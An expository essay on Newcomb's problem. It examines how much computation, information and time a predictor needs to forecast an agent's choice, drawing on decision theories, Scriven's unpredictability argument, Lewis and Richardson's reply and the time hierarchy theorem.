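# How powerful must the predictor in Newcomb's problem be compared with the agent it predicts?

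## What does Newcomb's problem assume about the predictor?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what her options will lead to. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000; the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps what she finds. Before she chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected her to two-box. She knows all of this except what the predictor forecast. In some tellings, such as Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor is an alien named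 Omega.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Wordings of Newcomb's problem vary. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reduces the problem to a small sum, a large sum and "a highly accurate predictor", and most discussions need no more detail than that. But to be accurate, the predictor has to measure the agent, model her and finish its calculation in time. How much measurement, modeling and calculation this takes depends partly on the agent, who may be calculating too.

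### Two arguments and the theories behind them

The dominance argument for two-boxing compares the rows of the table one column at a time. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the box or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. The agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not.

The expected-value argument for one-boxing weighs each payoff by how likely it is, given the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a predictor that has been right 99% of the time. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. (With these payoffs the arithmetic favours one box even when the predictor is barely better than a coin.)

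The dominance argument for two-boxing disappears if the columns of the payoff table are relabelled "predictor is right" and "predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither is better in both columns. Nozick printed both tables in a letter that filled most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*. Many readers had told him that dominance reasoning applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which the contents of the box are not. He had considered that reply himself and given it up because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father was either S, who carried a gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. The gene also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he picks baseball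 because that choice would make it likelier that T was his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice is evidence about who the father was but does not influence it, and Nozick thought influence was what mattered.

Causal decision theory (CDT) turns that verdict into a rule that the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. She assigns the same probability to states her act cannot influence, whichever act she considers. If she gives probability *p* to the box being full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so CDT favours two boxes for every value of *p*. Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act, so the agent picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome. On the usual reading EDT favours one box, though some refined versions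 favour two.

In functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would give the best result if every computation of that function returned it. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator causes the other's answer, but if both work, both display 7336. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an older relative, the agent chooses a plan for what to do after each possible observation, judging it as she would have before any observation came in. Both theories favour taking one box if the predictor runs or accurately models the agent's procedure. FDT relies on probabilities computed on the supposition that a function has an output which, mathematically, it lacks. As the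 philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute these probabilities, which they acknowledge is an open question.

The CDT calculation above does not use the predictor's accuracy. EDT uses the accuracy, but not where it comes from. FDT is the first of these theories to depend on what happens inside the predictor, because a predictor with a model of the agent is computing something, whereas a gene that happens to correlate with a choice is not.

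### What Nozick fixed and what he left open

Nozick's predictor is a "Being" in whose powers you have "enormous confidence". Nozick attached no number to the phrase, so *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) has to supply one before any calculation can start. In the 1974 column, he suggested that the Being might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of terrestrial psychology and measures the state of your brain before predicting. Which one it is doesn't affect the clash between dominance and expected value, but it matters a great deal for the question of relative power, because the student depends on instruments and a theory that may have gaps, and presumably has a deadline, while God has no such limits.

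Nozick did specify some conditions. If the Being predicts that you will let a random event decide, it leaves the opaque box empty, so flipping a coin does not get around the prediction. You know the rules, the Being knows that you know them, and so on. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Nozick's original essay also sets aside any influence backwards in time.

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the Being predicts your choice, how much it or you can compute, or whether it examines you before or after you start to think about the boxes. Several readers wrote that if the prediction came after they had begun to deliberate, they would do their best to settle on one box, and some hoped to change their minds at the last moment. "They gave the predictor too little credit," Nozick remarked. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 13 thought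 the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and 4 held that the predictor's existence leads to a contradiction. Of the rest, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both and 5 proposed some way of cheating. The physicist George Fredericks objected that the Being would have to know about every light signal due to reach your eyes, and so would have to collect information faster than light travels.

Neal, a statistician, states the conditions more fully than most. His predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. It examines each participant and fills the boxes, and can change nothing afterwards. The participant then enters a deliberation room with ample time, pencil and paper. The predictor is right with some probability R, which is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal also requires that nothing the participant knows while deliberating should alter her estimate of R, given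 either choice. An agent who could redo the predictor's calculation would violate this condition. If she worked out that the forecast was "one box", she would put the probability that the predictor was right at 1 if she took one box and 0 if she took two, instead of R. Neal's version therefore excludes an agent powerful enough to work out what the predictor forecast for her.

Telling her the forecast would have much the same effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, concludes that either the predictor is not accurate or it keeps its prediction to itself. A powerful enough predictor that does announce its prediction can steer the agent by choosing among the announcements that would come true once made.

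### Why a deterministic agent can still be hard to predict

Simulating a program means following its instructions one at a time while recording its state, which is the contents of its memory and its current place in the list of instructions. A person can do this on paper. The simulator gets the same answer as the program because it goes through the same states, but it has to carry out every step the program takes and also do the bookkeeping. The extra work of bookkeeping is called the simulation overhead.

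A deterministic program gives the same output every time it starts from the same state with the same input. Anyone who has the program can therefore predict its output by running it, but the run may take too long for the prediction to be ready in time. Suppose an agent takes a starting number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by N (the product of two enormous primes), repeats this a trillion times, and one-boxes if the last remainder is even. The procedure is short and involves no randomness, but a predictor that knows only the procedure and the starting number has no known method much faster than doing the trillion squarings. If it also knows the two primes, it can replace the squarings with a short calculation and finish almost at once.

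Nozick went further in the 1974 column, arguing that determinism does not entail predictability even in principle, because events might follow laws that are "not recursive", meaning that no program could compute their outcomes. Predictability also depends on where the predictor is. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish prediction by an observer outside the universe, who could know everything without disturbing anything, from embedded predictability, which is prediction by a subsystem of the universe. On Neal's conditions, Newcomb's predictor is embedded, so it has to compute with the same kind of matter as the agent.

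### Five kinds of power

"More powerful" can mean at least five things, and a predictor may be ahead on one and behind on another.

Time is the obvious resource to compare. Both speed and deadlines matter, since a machine that runs twice as fast can do no more computation if it has half as long. The order of events in Newcomb's problem favours the agent, because the predictor must finish before the boxes are filled, and Neal's participant can then think for as long as she needs.

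*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) models an agent with limited memory as an automaton with a fixed number of states. The agent receives signals about the world one at a time and has to decide at an unpredictable moment. With few states, it can retain only a crude summary of the signals. Some apparently irrational human behaviour then looks like the best use of a small memory. The paper also considers agents who choose among programs and are penalized for the complexity of the one they choose.

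Program length limits how much information a reasoner can start with. A long program can contain a table of answers, with one entry for each agent it is likely to face, and quickly look up what a short program would have to compute. Such a predictor could be slow and still be right about every agent in the table.

The strength of a predictor's axioms matters when it proves what the agent will do instead of simulating her. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency (assuming it is consistent). The stronger axioms of set theory, ZFC, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that its theorems are true. A reasoner with ZFC can therefore settle some questions about a reasoner limited to Peano arithmetic that the weaker one could not settle about itself, however long it ran.

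Another part of the predictor's power is its information about the agent. This information is decisive in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020), where one-boxing comes out ahead if the agent believes that the predictor's data make it "quasi-omniscient". In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven distinguishes data from information, because two computers with identical data can make different predictions if only one of them has found the right generalisation. Information can also substitute for time, as the two primes did in the squaring example, but it is rarely enough on its own. In an earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal argued that near-perfect prediction of a difficult choice would take both a precise measurement of the participant's brain and a very powerful computer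 to simulate what it does next.

### Stronger, weaker or matched

Authors have made quite different assumptions about how the predictor's resources compare with the agent's, often without saying so. Their work is spread across literatures that do not overlap much. Only some of it is in decision theory, while other work concerns free will and the prediction of human behaviour, or the theory of computation.

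In his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson assumes a "superintelligent" predictor, far stronger than the agent, and argues that it has to be. You could base your choice on anything in your head, for instance by counting the letters in some names you remember from summer camp and taking one box if the total is odd. He concludes that anyone who can reliably predict your choice can also predict everything else about you, and must be running a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of you. He repeated the claim in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). One commenter on the post objected that people are computationally bounded and cannot base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Another suggested that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether you had heard of it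 and accepted it. These replies seem right for most people, who would not choose in the way Aaronson describes, but his argument does show how powerful a predictor must be against an agent who uses everything available to her.

Neal's recent paper mainly considers a weaker predictor, which uses present-day technology and relies on statistical patterns in what people with various backgrounds tend to choose. This predictor doesn't simulate anyone, and it has much less computing power than the brains whose choices it predicts. It will often be wrong, but Neal argues that it can still be right often enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Decision theorists also discuss a more extreme case, agent simulates predictor (ASP), in which the agent can compute exactly what the weaker predictor will do.

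The closest source on a predictor matched with its chooser is Scriven, who wrote before Nozick's essay and was not discussing Newcomb's problem. Scriven's chooser wants to falsify whatever the predictor concludes about him, whereas Newcomb's agent wants money. He knows the information the predictor is using and can work out its consequences before he must act. Most tellings of Newcomb's problem don't consider a chooser with such comparable resources. David Lewis, later a leading defender of CDT, and Jane Shelby Richardson answered Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They distinguish knowledge of data and laws from the amount of calculation each side can do. They see no obstacle to both sides having perfect knowledge, but the amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does.

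## Can an agent defeat the predictor by working out its own prediction?

An agent who knew Omega's prediction could make it false by doing the opposite. Omega does not reveal its prediction, but an agent with the same information and enough time might work it out by repeating Omega's calculation. Lewis and Richardson call this strategy duplicating and violating the prediction. Scriven's argument that some human choices are unpredictable even in principle is based on it.

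### The argument from duplication

Scriven began with forecasts that defeat themselves once people hear them, then noticed that a forecast can do this without being announced. An insurance agent who rejects a bad driver's application in effect tells him to expect another accident, and the driver may take more care as a result. A chooser who merely suspects that someone has made a prediction about him can work out the prediction himself.

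In the formal version, a predictor P tries to infer the choice of a chooser C from a body of information. The argument has three premises:

1. C chooses rationally between at least two alternatives, and is physically able to take any of them.
2. C is "contrapredictive", which means that he gains more from surprising P than he could lose by taking a worse alternative.
3. C knows what information P has, and can work out everything it implies about his choice before he has to choose.

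Suppose P's information implies a true prediction of which alternative C will choose. By the third premise, C can derive the same prediction, and he knows that a rational P has derived it too. By the first two premises, C can choose a different alternative and wants to. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the supposition. So P's information implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

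If everything P knows is true, it can't imply a false prediction, so it must imply none. Giving P more knowledge doesn't help if C gets it too. Scriven thought this was much worse for P than having to keep a prediction secret, because a secret prediction is still a prediction, and here P can't make one.

One objection is that the first premise begs the question, because someone who knew everything about C might make a prediction that C could not help fulfilling. Scriven answered with an experiment in which a predictor announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an omniscient predictor would have said. After ten rounds, Scriven has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched the omniscient predictor's is 1 in 1,024.

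P gains nothing by working out its prediction and then reversing it, which is another common suggestion. As Lewis and Richardson note, C duplicates whatever P finally settles on, however many times P reverses itself first. But an onlooker who sees P predict "left" can predict "right", unless C wants to defy her too and knows what she knows. Even then, Scriven points out, someone with *n* alternatives can falsify at most *n* − 1 conflicting predictions, so an agent choosing between one box and two can't prove two disagreeing predictors wrong at once.

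The argument also fails if C is mistaken about what P knows. Scriven applied this to God, who he thought can know what we will do only by hiding what he knows from us or by removing our capacity to want to defy him. An Omega that scanned the agent's brain and kept the scan secret would escape the argument in the same way. If both sides have the same information, the argument depends on how much each can calculate.

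### The Compatibility Premise

Lewis and Richardson point out that a predictor's failure proves something about predictability in principle only if the predictor had everything it needed. Otherwise a better predictor might have succeeded. So Scriven has to give the predictor enough calculation to finish its prediction. He also has to give the chooser, whom Lewis and Richardson call "the avoider", enough to learn the prediction in time to violate it. But the predictor has to keep up with whatever the avoider works out, including the avoider's attempt to keep up with the predictor. Scriven took it for granted that both can have enough calculation at the same time, and Lewis and Richardson call this hidden assumption the Compatibility Premise.

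Let *p* and *a* be the amounts of calculation available to the predictor and the avoider. Let *f*(*a*) be the amount the predictor needs to finish against an avoider with budget *a*, and let *g*(*p*) be the amount the avoider needs to duplicate a predictor with budget *p*. The Compatibility Premise is that some pair (*p*, *a*) satisfies both *p* ≥ *f*(*a*) and *a* ≥ *g*(*p*).

Lewis and Richardson drew two diagrams, with the predictor's budget on the vertical axis and the avoider's on the horizontal. Each point represents a contest between a predictor and an avoider with those budgets. If the premise is true, both finish in a region at the upper right; otherwise, at least one of them runs out of budget at every point.

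Some invented numbers show how either could happen. If each side needs 10 steps plus half of the other's budget, both can finish with 20 steps each. But if each side needs at least one step more than the other has, then *p* ≥ *a* + 1 and *a* ≥ *p* + 1, so *p* ≥ *p* + 2, which is impossible. Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race, in which a stable pair of armament levels exists only if both countries can be satisfied at the same time.

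When the premise is false, the outcome depends on who can finish calculating. If the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't, the avoider never learns the prediction, and the predictor predicts him correctly. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. The avoider may duplicate that guess and defy it. If he doesn't, it's "guess against guess", and the predictor might be right by luck.

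Lewis and Richardson found no reason to accept the premise, and they treated the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it. If the world is deterministic, there is a good argument for rejecting it. The complete facts about the avoider and his surroundings, together with the laws of nature, imply what he will do. A predictor that has those facts, makes no errors and completes the calculation therefore gets the right answer. If the avoider also completed his calculation, he would make that answer wrong, which is a contradiction. So they can't both finish, however much time and computing power each has.

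Whether an agent can do this depends on what counts as finishing the prediction. A predictor that applies a quick rule of thumb will always produce an output, and an avoider can easily copy the rule and do the opposite of what it predicts. But that predictor hasn't done the calculation the task requires, and its failure doesn't show what a better one could do. If the predictor and the avoider work by simulating each other, they can't both finish, because the avoider has to simulate the predictor simulating the avoider, and so on without end.

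According to Lewis and Richardson, someone could accept the Compatibility Premise without noticing because of an ambiguity in the claim that both sides can, in principle, do enough calculation to finish. The claim could mean that for every *a* there is a large enough *p*, and for every *p* there is a large enough *a*, which they accept. Or it could mean that there is a single pair in which each is large enough for the other, which is the Compatibility Premise. The second reading doesn't follow from the first, just as the fact that every whole number has a larger one doesn't imply that there are two whole numbers each larger than the other.

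Lewis and Richardson accept part of Scriven's result: for any possible predictor, there is a possible avoider whom it can't predict. But Scriven wanted a single avoider whom no possible predictor could predict. An agent may well be able to defeat a particular Omega by duplicating its calculation, but a more powerful Omega could still predict that agent.

### An avoider with no limit

Scriven could try to drop the Compatibility Premise by letting the avoider calculate without limit. The avoider would then wait to choose until he had either duplicated the prediction or established that the predictor couldn't finish. Lewis and Richardson agree that nobody could predict such an avoider, because he can always make the prediction require more calculation than the predictor can do.

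Lewis and Richardson reply that if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If both are unlimited, each keeps calculating until it has finished. If one finishes, the other can eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise is true. If the premise is false, neither ever stops. An unlimited avoider therefore needs to be able to calculate endlessly, not just to do any given amount of calculation, however large. Lewis and Richardson deny that this is possible even in principle.

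This reply seems right, and for Newcomb's problem the point is simpler still, because an agent who calculates forever never takes a box. Scriven's third premise already gave the avoider a deadline, which leaves unlimited speed as the only way for him to be unlimited. An agent who will eventually choose has some finite budget, and a predictor with a sufficiently larger one can follow her to the end. (How much larger it has to be depends on the simulation overhead and on a result called the time hierarchy theorem.)

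### Predictors inside and outside the system

Many later writers discuss a version, which they call the paradox of predictability, in which the predictor has to reveal its prediction. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton. A superintelligent predictor knows every physical law and every detail of a machine that will light either a red bulb or a blue bulb at noon. At 11:59 the predictor has to record its prediction by pressing a red or a blue button. A simple circuit detects which button it pressed and lights the bulb of the other color. The prediction is wrong whichever button the predictor presses, even though it understands the circuit perfectly.

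Lewis and Richardson's reply doesn't help this predictor. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, separates the two versions. In Scriven's version, the device simulates the predictor, so it matters which of them calculates faster. If the predictor has to reveal its prediction, the circuit can defeat it with almost no computing power, however much time and computing power the predictor has, because the prediction is one of the causes of the event it is about.

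According to Takács, Rummens and Cuypers hold that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the physical universe, the system receives the prediction, and a mechanism in the system acts against the prediction. A predictor outside the universe would have no causal link to the system, so the system could never receive its prediction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that such a predictor could predict everything, including what counterpredictive devices do, because its prediction isn't an event in the history it predicts.

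A predictor inside the universe can still predict correctly, though. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that such a predictor can compute the right answer and store it physically in memory, but can't reveal it without making it false. Rummens also has doubts about the outside predictor, since it's unclear what powers something "outside of the universe" would have, and he suggests that it may be better to drop the idea.

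Newcomb's Omega is usually inside the universe and keeps its prediction secret, like the predictor with the stored answer. But Omega also acts on its prediction when it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and Rummens warns that a predictor who uses secret knowledge in its dealings with an agent may give the agent a way to discover that knowledge. If the agent could weigh the box or see inside, she would learn the prediction without doing any calculation, and extra computing power would no longer protect Omega.

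The philosopher Victor Gijsbers thinks it makes no difference whether the predictor is inside or outside the universe. According to Takács, Gijsbers traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the first on itself, then runs forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever", so the answer would be wrong either way. A proof that constructs a system that consults its supposed predictor and does the opposite is called a diagonal argument. Gijsbers argues that if the universe can run the algorithm that produces a prediction, something in the universe can run it and do the opposite. A predictor outside the universe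 that used the same algorithm would then be wrong too, even though it had not revealed its prediction.

Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but denies that undecidability explains every case of the paradox. Nothing in the bulb example is undecidable, because anyone who knows which button the predictor will press knows which bulb will light. He adds that a system built to defy one algorithm couldn't respond if an outside predictor switched to a different one, because nothing an outside predictor does can affect the system.

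The halting problem also has little bearing on an agent with a deadline. Turing's proof is about a program that has to be right about all programs, including those that may never stop, whereas Omega only has to be right about one agent who will choose by a certain time. Her choice is computable, because running her program on all the input it will receive, up to the deadline, shows what she does, though this may take a great deal of computation.

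### Does the paradox rule out every omniscient predictor?

Takács draws the strongest conclusion from the paradox, that an omniscient predictor "cannot exist, even in a Platonic sense". Her predictor is a physical system that knows all the laws of nature, can carry out every relevant calculation, and is part of what it predicts. Such a predictor can't be right about every event, because the circuit prevents it from being right about the bulbs.

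Dorst points out that the example rules out only the combination of a predictor that is always right, a circuit that receives its prediction, and no malfunction. Dorst adds that the predictor and the circuit can coexist if any part of this combination is missing, for instance if the circuit never receives the prediction. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, likewise argue that resolving the paradox doesn't require denying that a perfect predictor could exist inside the universe. They show that the same incoherence can arise in everyday cases. I can't correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow if my saying so will lead you not to have them, but that doesn't make breakfasts unpredictable.

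In another argument, Takács imagines that Peter has a computer with complete data about his own brain. It calculates what he will decide later and shows him the result. Reading the result changes his brain, so the data are now out of date. If he updates the data and runs the calculation again, reading the new result changes his brain again. She concludes that Peter can never know his decision in advance, because he can always contradict the prediction.

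But a changed brain state doesn't have to lead to a changed decision. If the screen shows that Peter will eat lunch, he may well read it and go to lunch. In Ismael's example of a self-fulfilling answer, a machine is asked whether the answer it is about to display is "yes". It can display "yes" and be right. Takács's argument shows only that Peter has no guarantee that the prediction will still be correct after he reads it.

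Takács extends the argument from Peter to other people with an idea from Karl Popper. Once an agent has information about her predictor, what she does depends on what the predictor does, so the two form a single system and predicting her becomes a kind of self-prediction. The 1966 reply applies here, although Takács doesn't discuss it. The agent can make her choice depend on Omega's conclusion only if something reveals it to her or she completes the calculation herself. She might know Omega's program and still lack the time to finish running it. Her choice then depends on the part of the calculation she finished, and a predictor with enough computing power can work out how far she will get and what she will do when she gives up.

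So Takács's claim fails for silent predictors, since her own theorem allows that a physical predictor may be right about "another, completely independent physical agent". It holds for predictors that have to announce their predictions to anyone who asks, but Lewis and Richardson never disputed that. Newcomb's problem needs only a predictor that is usually right about a single choice and doesn't reveal its prediction, not one that is right about everything, including itself, and tells everyone.

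Special relativity gives a better reason than defiance to doubt that a predictor could be omniscient. Ismael argues that no system inside the universe ever has enough information to fix the future. Nothing travels faster than light, so influences that haven't yet reached a predictor could still affect a later event. This supports Fredericks's objection about light signals. It limits how certain Omega can be, but few outside influences reach an agent deliberating in a closed room, so Omega could still be highly accurate.

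### What a Newcomb agent does with a known prediction

Suppose the agent knows what Omega forecast, either because she duplicated its calculation or because someone leaked the result. There are two possible forecasts and she could do two things in response to each, which makes four possible ways of responding.

| Response | If she learns "one box" | If she learns "two boxes" | Predictions that come true |
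|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes one, gets $0 | "One box" |
| Always two boxes | Takes two, gets $1,001,000 | Takes two, gets $1,000 | "Two boxes" |
| Conform | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes two, gets $1,000 | Both |
| Violate | Takes two, gets $1,001,000 | Takes one, gets $0 | Neither |

Only the violator defeats every prediction. For each of the other three, at least one prediction is stable, meaning it is still true after the agent learns it and responds. For a conformist, two are stable, and Omega can't use computing power, however great, to choose between them, because whichever it makes will be correct.

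An agent who wants only money will take both boxes whichever forecast she learns, because doing so gets her $1,000 more than taking one, as in the dominance argument.

CDT and EDT agree on this. EDT no longer gives her its usual reason to take one box, because she already knows what the opaque box contains and her choice provides no further evidence about it. But the argument assumes that she chooses an act after learning the forecast. A follower of FDT or UDT would compare whole rows of the table, considering which ones Omega is likely to reward, and may choose a different one.

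The money-seeking agent is easy to predict. "Two boxes" is a stable prediction for her because it will come true even if she duplicates Omega's entire calculation. She could prove Omega wrong by taking one box, but she has no reason to, since she would leave $1,000 behind. The same goes for Nozick's readers who hoped to change their minds at the last moment. They wanted the extra $1,000 rather than to embarrass the Being, and a predictor that foresaw their change of mind would have left their opaque boxes empty.

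Under the general form of Scriven's definition, a contrapredictive agent must prefer the worst outcome in which she surprises the predictor to the best outcome in which she doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, counting only money, the worst surprise is worth $0 and the best fulfilled prediction is worth $1,000,000, so the money-seeker isn't contrapredictive by this definition either.

This test is stricter than necessary here, because an agent who knows the forecast only has to compare the two payoffs possible under it. If Omega predicts one box, defying the prediction earns her $1,000 more than conforming, and if Omega predicts two boxes, defying it costs her $1,000. So she will violate either prediction if proving Omega wrong is worth more than $1,000 to her. The paradox arises only if the agent has this preference and enough computing power to finish calculating the prediction.

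No prediction Omega makes about such an agent can be correct, but it still has to either fill the opaque box or leave it empty. If it leaves the box empty whenever it can't work out an answer, it is in effect predicting that she will take both boxes. Once she works this out, she takes only the opaque box, which makes the prediction wrong and leaves her with nothing.

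## How much more computing power does a predictor need?

To prove Omega wrong, an agent has to finish Omega's calculation before she chooses, so she needs time for as many steps as the calculation takes. In the simplest case, Omega has the agent's program, her exact starting state and everything she will see before choosing. It then needs only enough computing time to run her program, and the theory of computation gives a fairly precise idea of how much that is. An Omega that knows only her past behavior may need far more computing time.

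### Two programs cannot each run the other to the end

Suppose program A simulates program B step by step until B stops, and then acts on the result. A takes at least one step to simulate each step of B and at least one more to act, so A takes more steps than B. If B simulates A in the same way, B takes more steps than A. These can't both be true, so at least one simulation doesn't finish. If neither program has a rule for giving up, both run forever.

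The proof depends on how many steps each program takes, so moving one of them to a faster computer doesn't help. It also doesn't matter what the programs do with their results. Lewis and Richardson reached a contradiction because the avoider would falsify whatever he learned, but this proof also applies to an agent who would go along with Omega's prediction. If Omega runs the agent's program to the end, the agent can't have run Omega's to the end.

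The proof covers only step-by-step simulation, though. Suppose B calculates for an hour and then takes one box whatever the answer is. If A notices this in B's code, it can predict B in seconds. Ruling out every such shortcut requires a stronger result.

### The time hierarchy theorem

That result is about Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computers. A Turing machine follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on one or more tapes. Each tape has a head, which reads or writes one symbol per step and can then move one place left or right. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine and simulate it.

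Let *n* be the length of the input, and let *f*(*n*) and *g*(*n*) be two limits on the number of steps. A machine must be able to compute each limit within the time it allows, which is true of ordinary functions such as *n*². By the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved, machines limited to about *g*(*n*) steps can solve some yes-or-no problem that no machine limited to about *f*(*n*) steps can solve, provided that *f*(*n*) × log *f*(*n*) becomes negligible compared with *g*(*n*) as *n* grows.

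Arora and Barak (2006), in *Diagonalization*, a draft textbook chapter, prove the case where the limits are *n* and *n*^1.5. The proof is a diagonal argument:

1. Every string of symbols *x* describes some machine, M*x*. Build a machine D that takes *x* as its input and simulates M*x* on that same input *x* for *n*^1.4 steps.
2. If M*x* answers 0 or 1 within that time, D gives the opposite answer. If M*x* hasn't answered, D answers 0.
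3. Suppose a machine M always gives the same answers as D, but takes only *cn* steps for some constant *c*. Simulating M takes at most a constant times *n* log *n* steps, which is less than *n*^1.4 once *n* is large enough.
4. M has infinitely many descriptions, so one of them is long enough. Given that description as input, D finishes simulating M and then gives the opposite answer, so M and D disagree after all.

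In Newcomb terms, M is a would-be predictor and D is an agent who works out M's prediction and does the opposite. The proof gives D only a little more time than M. It applies to any M that runs within the time limit, whether M uses simulation, a shortcut or a table of answers.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the same argument to people and animals making decisions, whom he calls "deciders". Each has a limited time T to answer a yes-or-no question, and Lloyd counts silence at the deadline as No. Suppose a table has a numbered row for every decider and a numbered column for every question, and each entry is the decider's answer within time T. If a predictor could work out any entry within time T, a decider could use the same method to find what decider number *k* answers to question number *k*, and give the opposite answer. This decider also has a row in the table,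 so her answer to the question with her own number would have to be the opposite of itself. Any general method of predicting deciders must therefore sometimes take longer than they do.

Lloyd concludes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computational effort as we put into making them. The proof doesn't support "on average", because it shows only that a method meant for all deciders will be slow for some of them. Most deciders may be easy to predict. For example, an agent who squares a number a trillion times, modulo the product of two primes, is easy to predict for anyone who knows the primes. The theorem also concerns problems with infinitely many inputs, and Omega may have only one agent to predict. For any single agent, either "print 'one box'" or "print 'two boxes'" is a program that gives the right prediction at once. Omega still has to work out which program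 is right for whichever agent it meets.

### What simulation costs

The theorem contains a logarithm because simulating the agent takes extra steps. The agent's machine may have several tapes whose heads move independently, while a universal machine has a fixed number of tapes. The universal machine can store all the agent's tapes as parallel tracks on one tape, but that tape has only one head, so the machine slides the tracks back and forth under it. If the agent takes T steps, a track can hold up to T symbols, and sliding whole tracks at every step could take about T² steps in total.

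Leaving gaps between the symbols makes this much faster, because most slides then only have to fill the nearest gap. At most half of the slides go beyond the smallest group of symbols, at most a quarter go beyond a group twice that size, and so on. Slides of each size take about T steps in total, and there are about log₂ T sizes, so the whole simulation takes about T × log₂ T steps. The exact figure also includes a constant that depends on how many tapes, symbols and states the agent's machine has.

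Suppose the agent takes 10¹² steps. The base-2 logarithm of 10¹² is about 40, so Omega needs about 4 × 10¹³ steps to simulate her, ignoring the constant factor. The logarithm of 4 × 10¹³ is about 45, so the agent would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ steps to simulate that whole calculation. But then she would no longer be the 10¹²-step agent Omega had prepared for, and Omega would need about 9 × 10¹⁶ steps to simulate her to the end. If both computers perform 10¹² steps a second, the agent's original deliberation takes one second and Omega's simulation of it takes 40 seconds. The agent's longer deliberation takes half an hour, and simulating that takes about a day.

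No pair of budgets lets Omega and the agent each simulate the other. Omega's budget *p* would have to be at least *a* × log₂ *a*, where *a* is the agent's budget, and *a* would have to be at least *p* × log₂ *p*. For any budget above two steps, the logarithm is greater than 1, so each budget would have to be greater than the other. The Compatibility Premise is therefore false for a predictor and an agent that rely on simulating each other.

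An agent with 1.8 × 10¹⁵ steps can beat an Omega with 4 × 10¹³. Omega runs out of steps long before its simulation of her finishes, so it must use a timeout rule, which sets what it predicts for an unfinished agent. She can apply the same rule herself and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

The universal machine needs only a constant factor more memory than the machine it simulates, so the theorem for memory, unlike the one for time, has no logarithmic factor, as Arora and Barak explain. The logarithm for time depends partly on the model of computation. If Omega has the same kind of computer as the agent, it can load her program and run it directly, in hardly more steps than she takes.

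### Information about the agent

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson argues that Alice needs only "a bit more computational power than Bob has" to predict him. In his example, a program that takes *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps. He therefore thinks the time hierarchy theorem shouldn't reassure someone who doesn't want to be predictable, because it may prevent Bob from predicting himself but can't prevent Alice from predicting him.

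That example understates the extra computation a predictor usually needs, because it describes what happens as inputs become extremely long. For an agent who takes 10¹² steps, *n* is a million, and *n*^2.0001 is only about 0.14% more than *n*², whereas the simulation described above takes 40 times as many steps as the agent. The extra factor of *n*^0.0001 doesn't exceed the logarithm until *n* has more than 50,000 digits. Still, a predictor with a faster computer or an earlier start could easily make up a factor of 40, so I see no reason to reject his conclusion.

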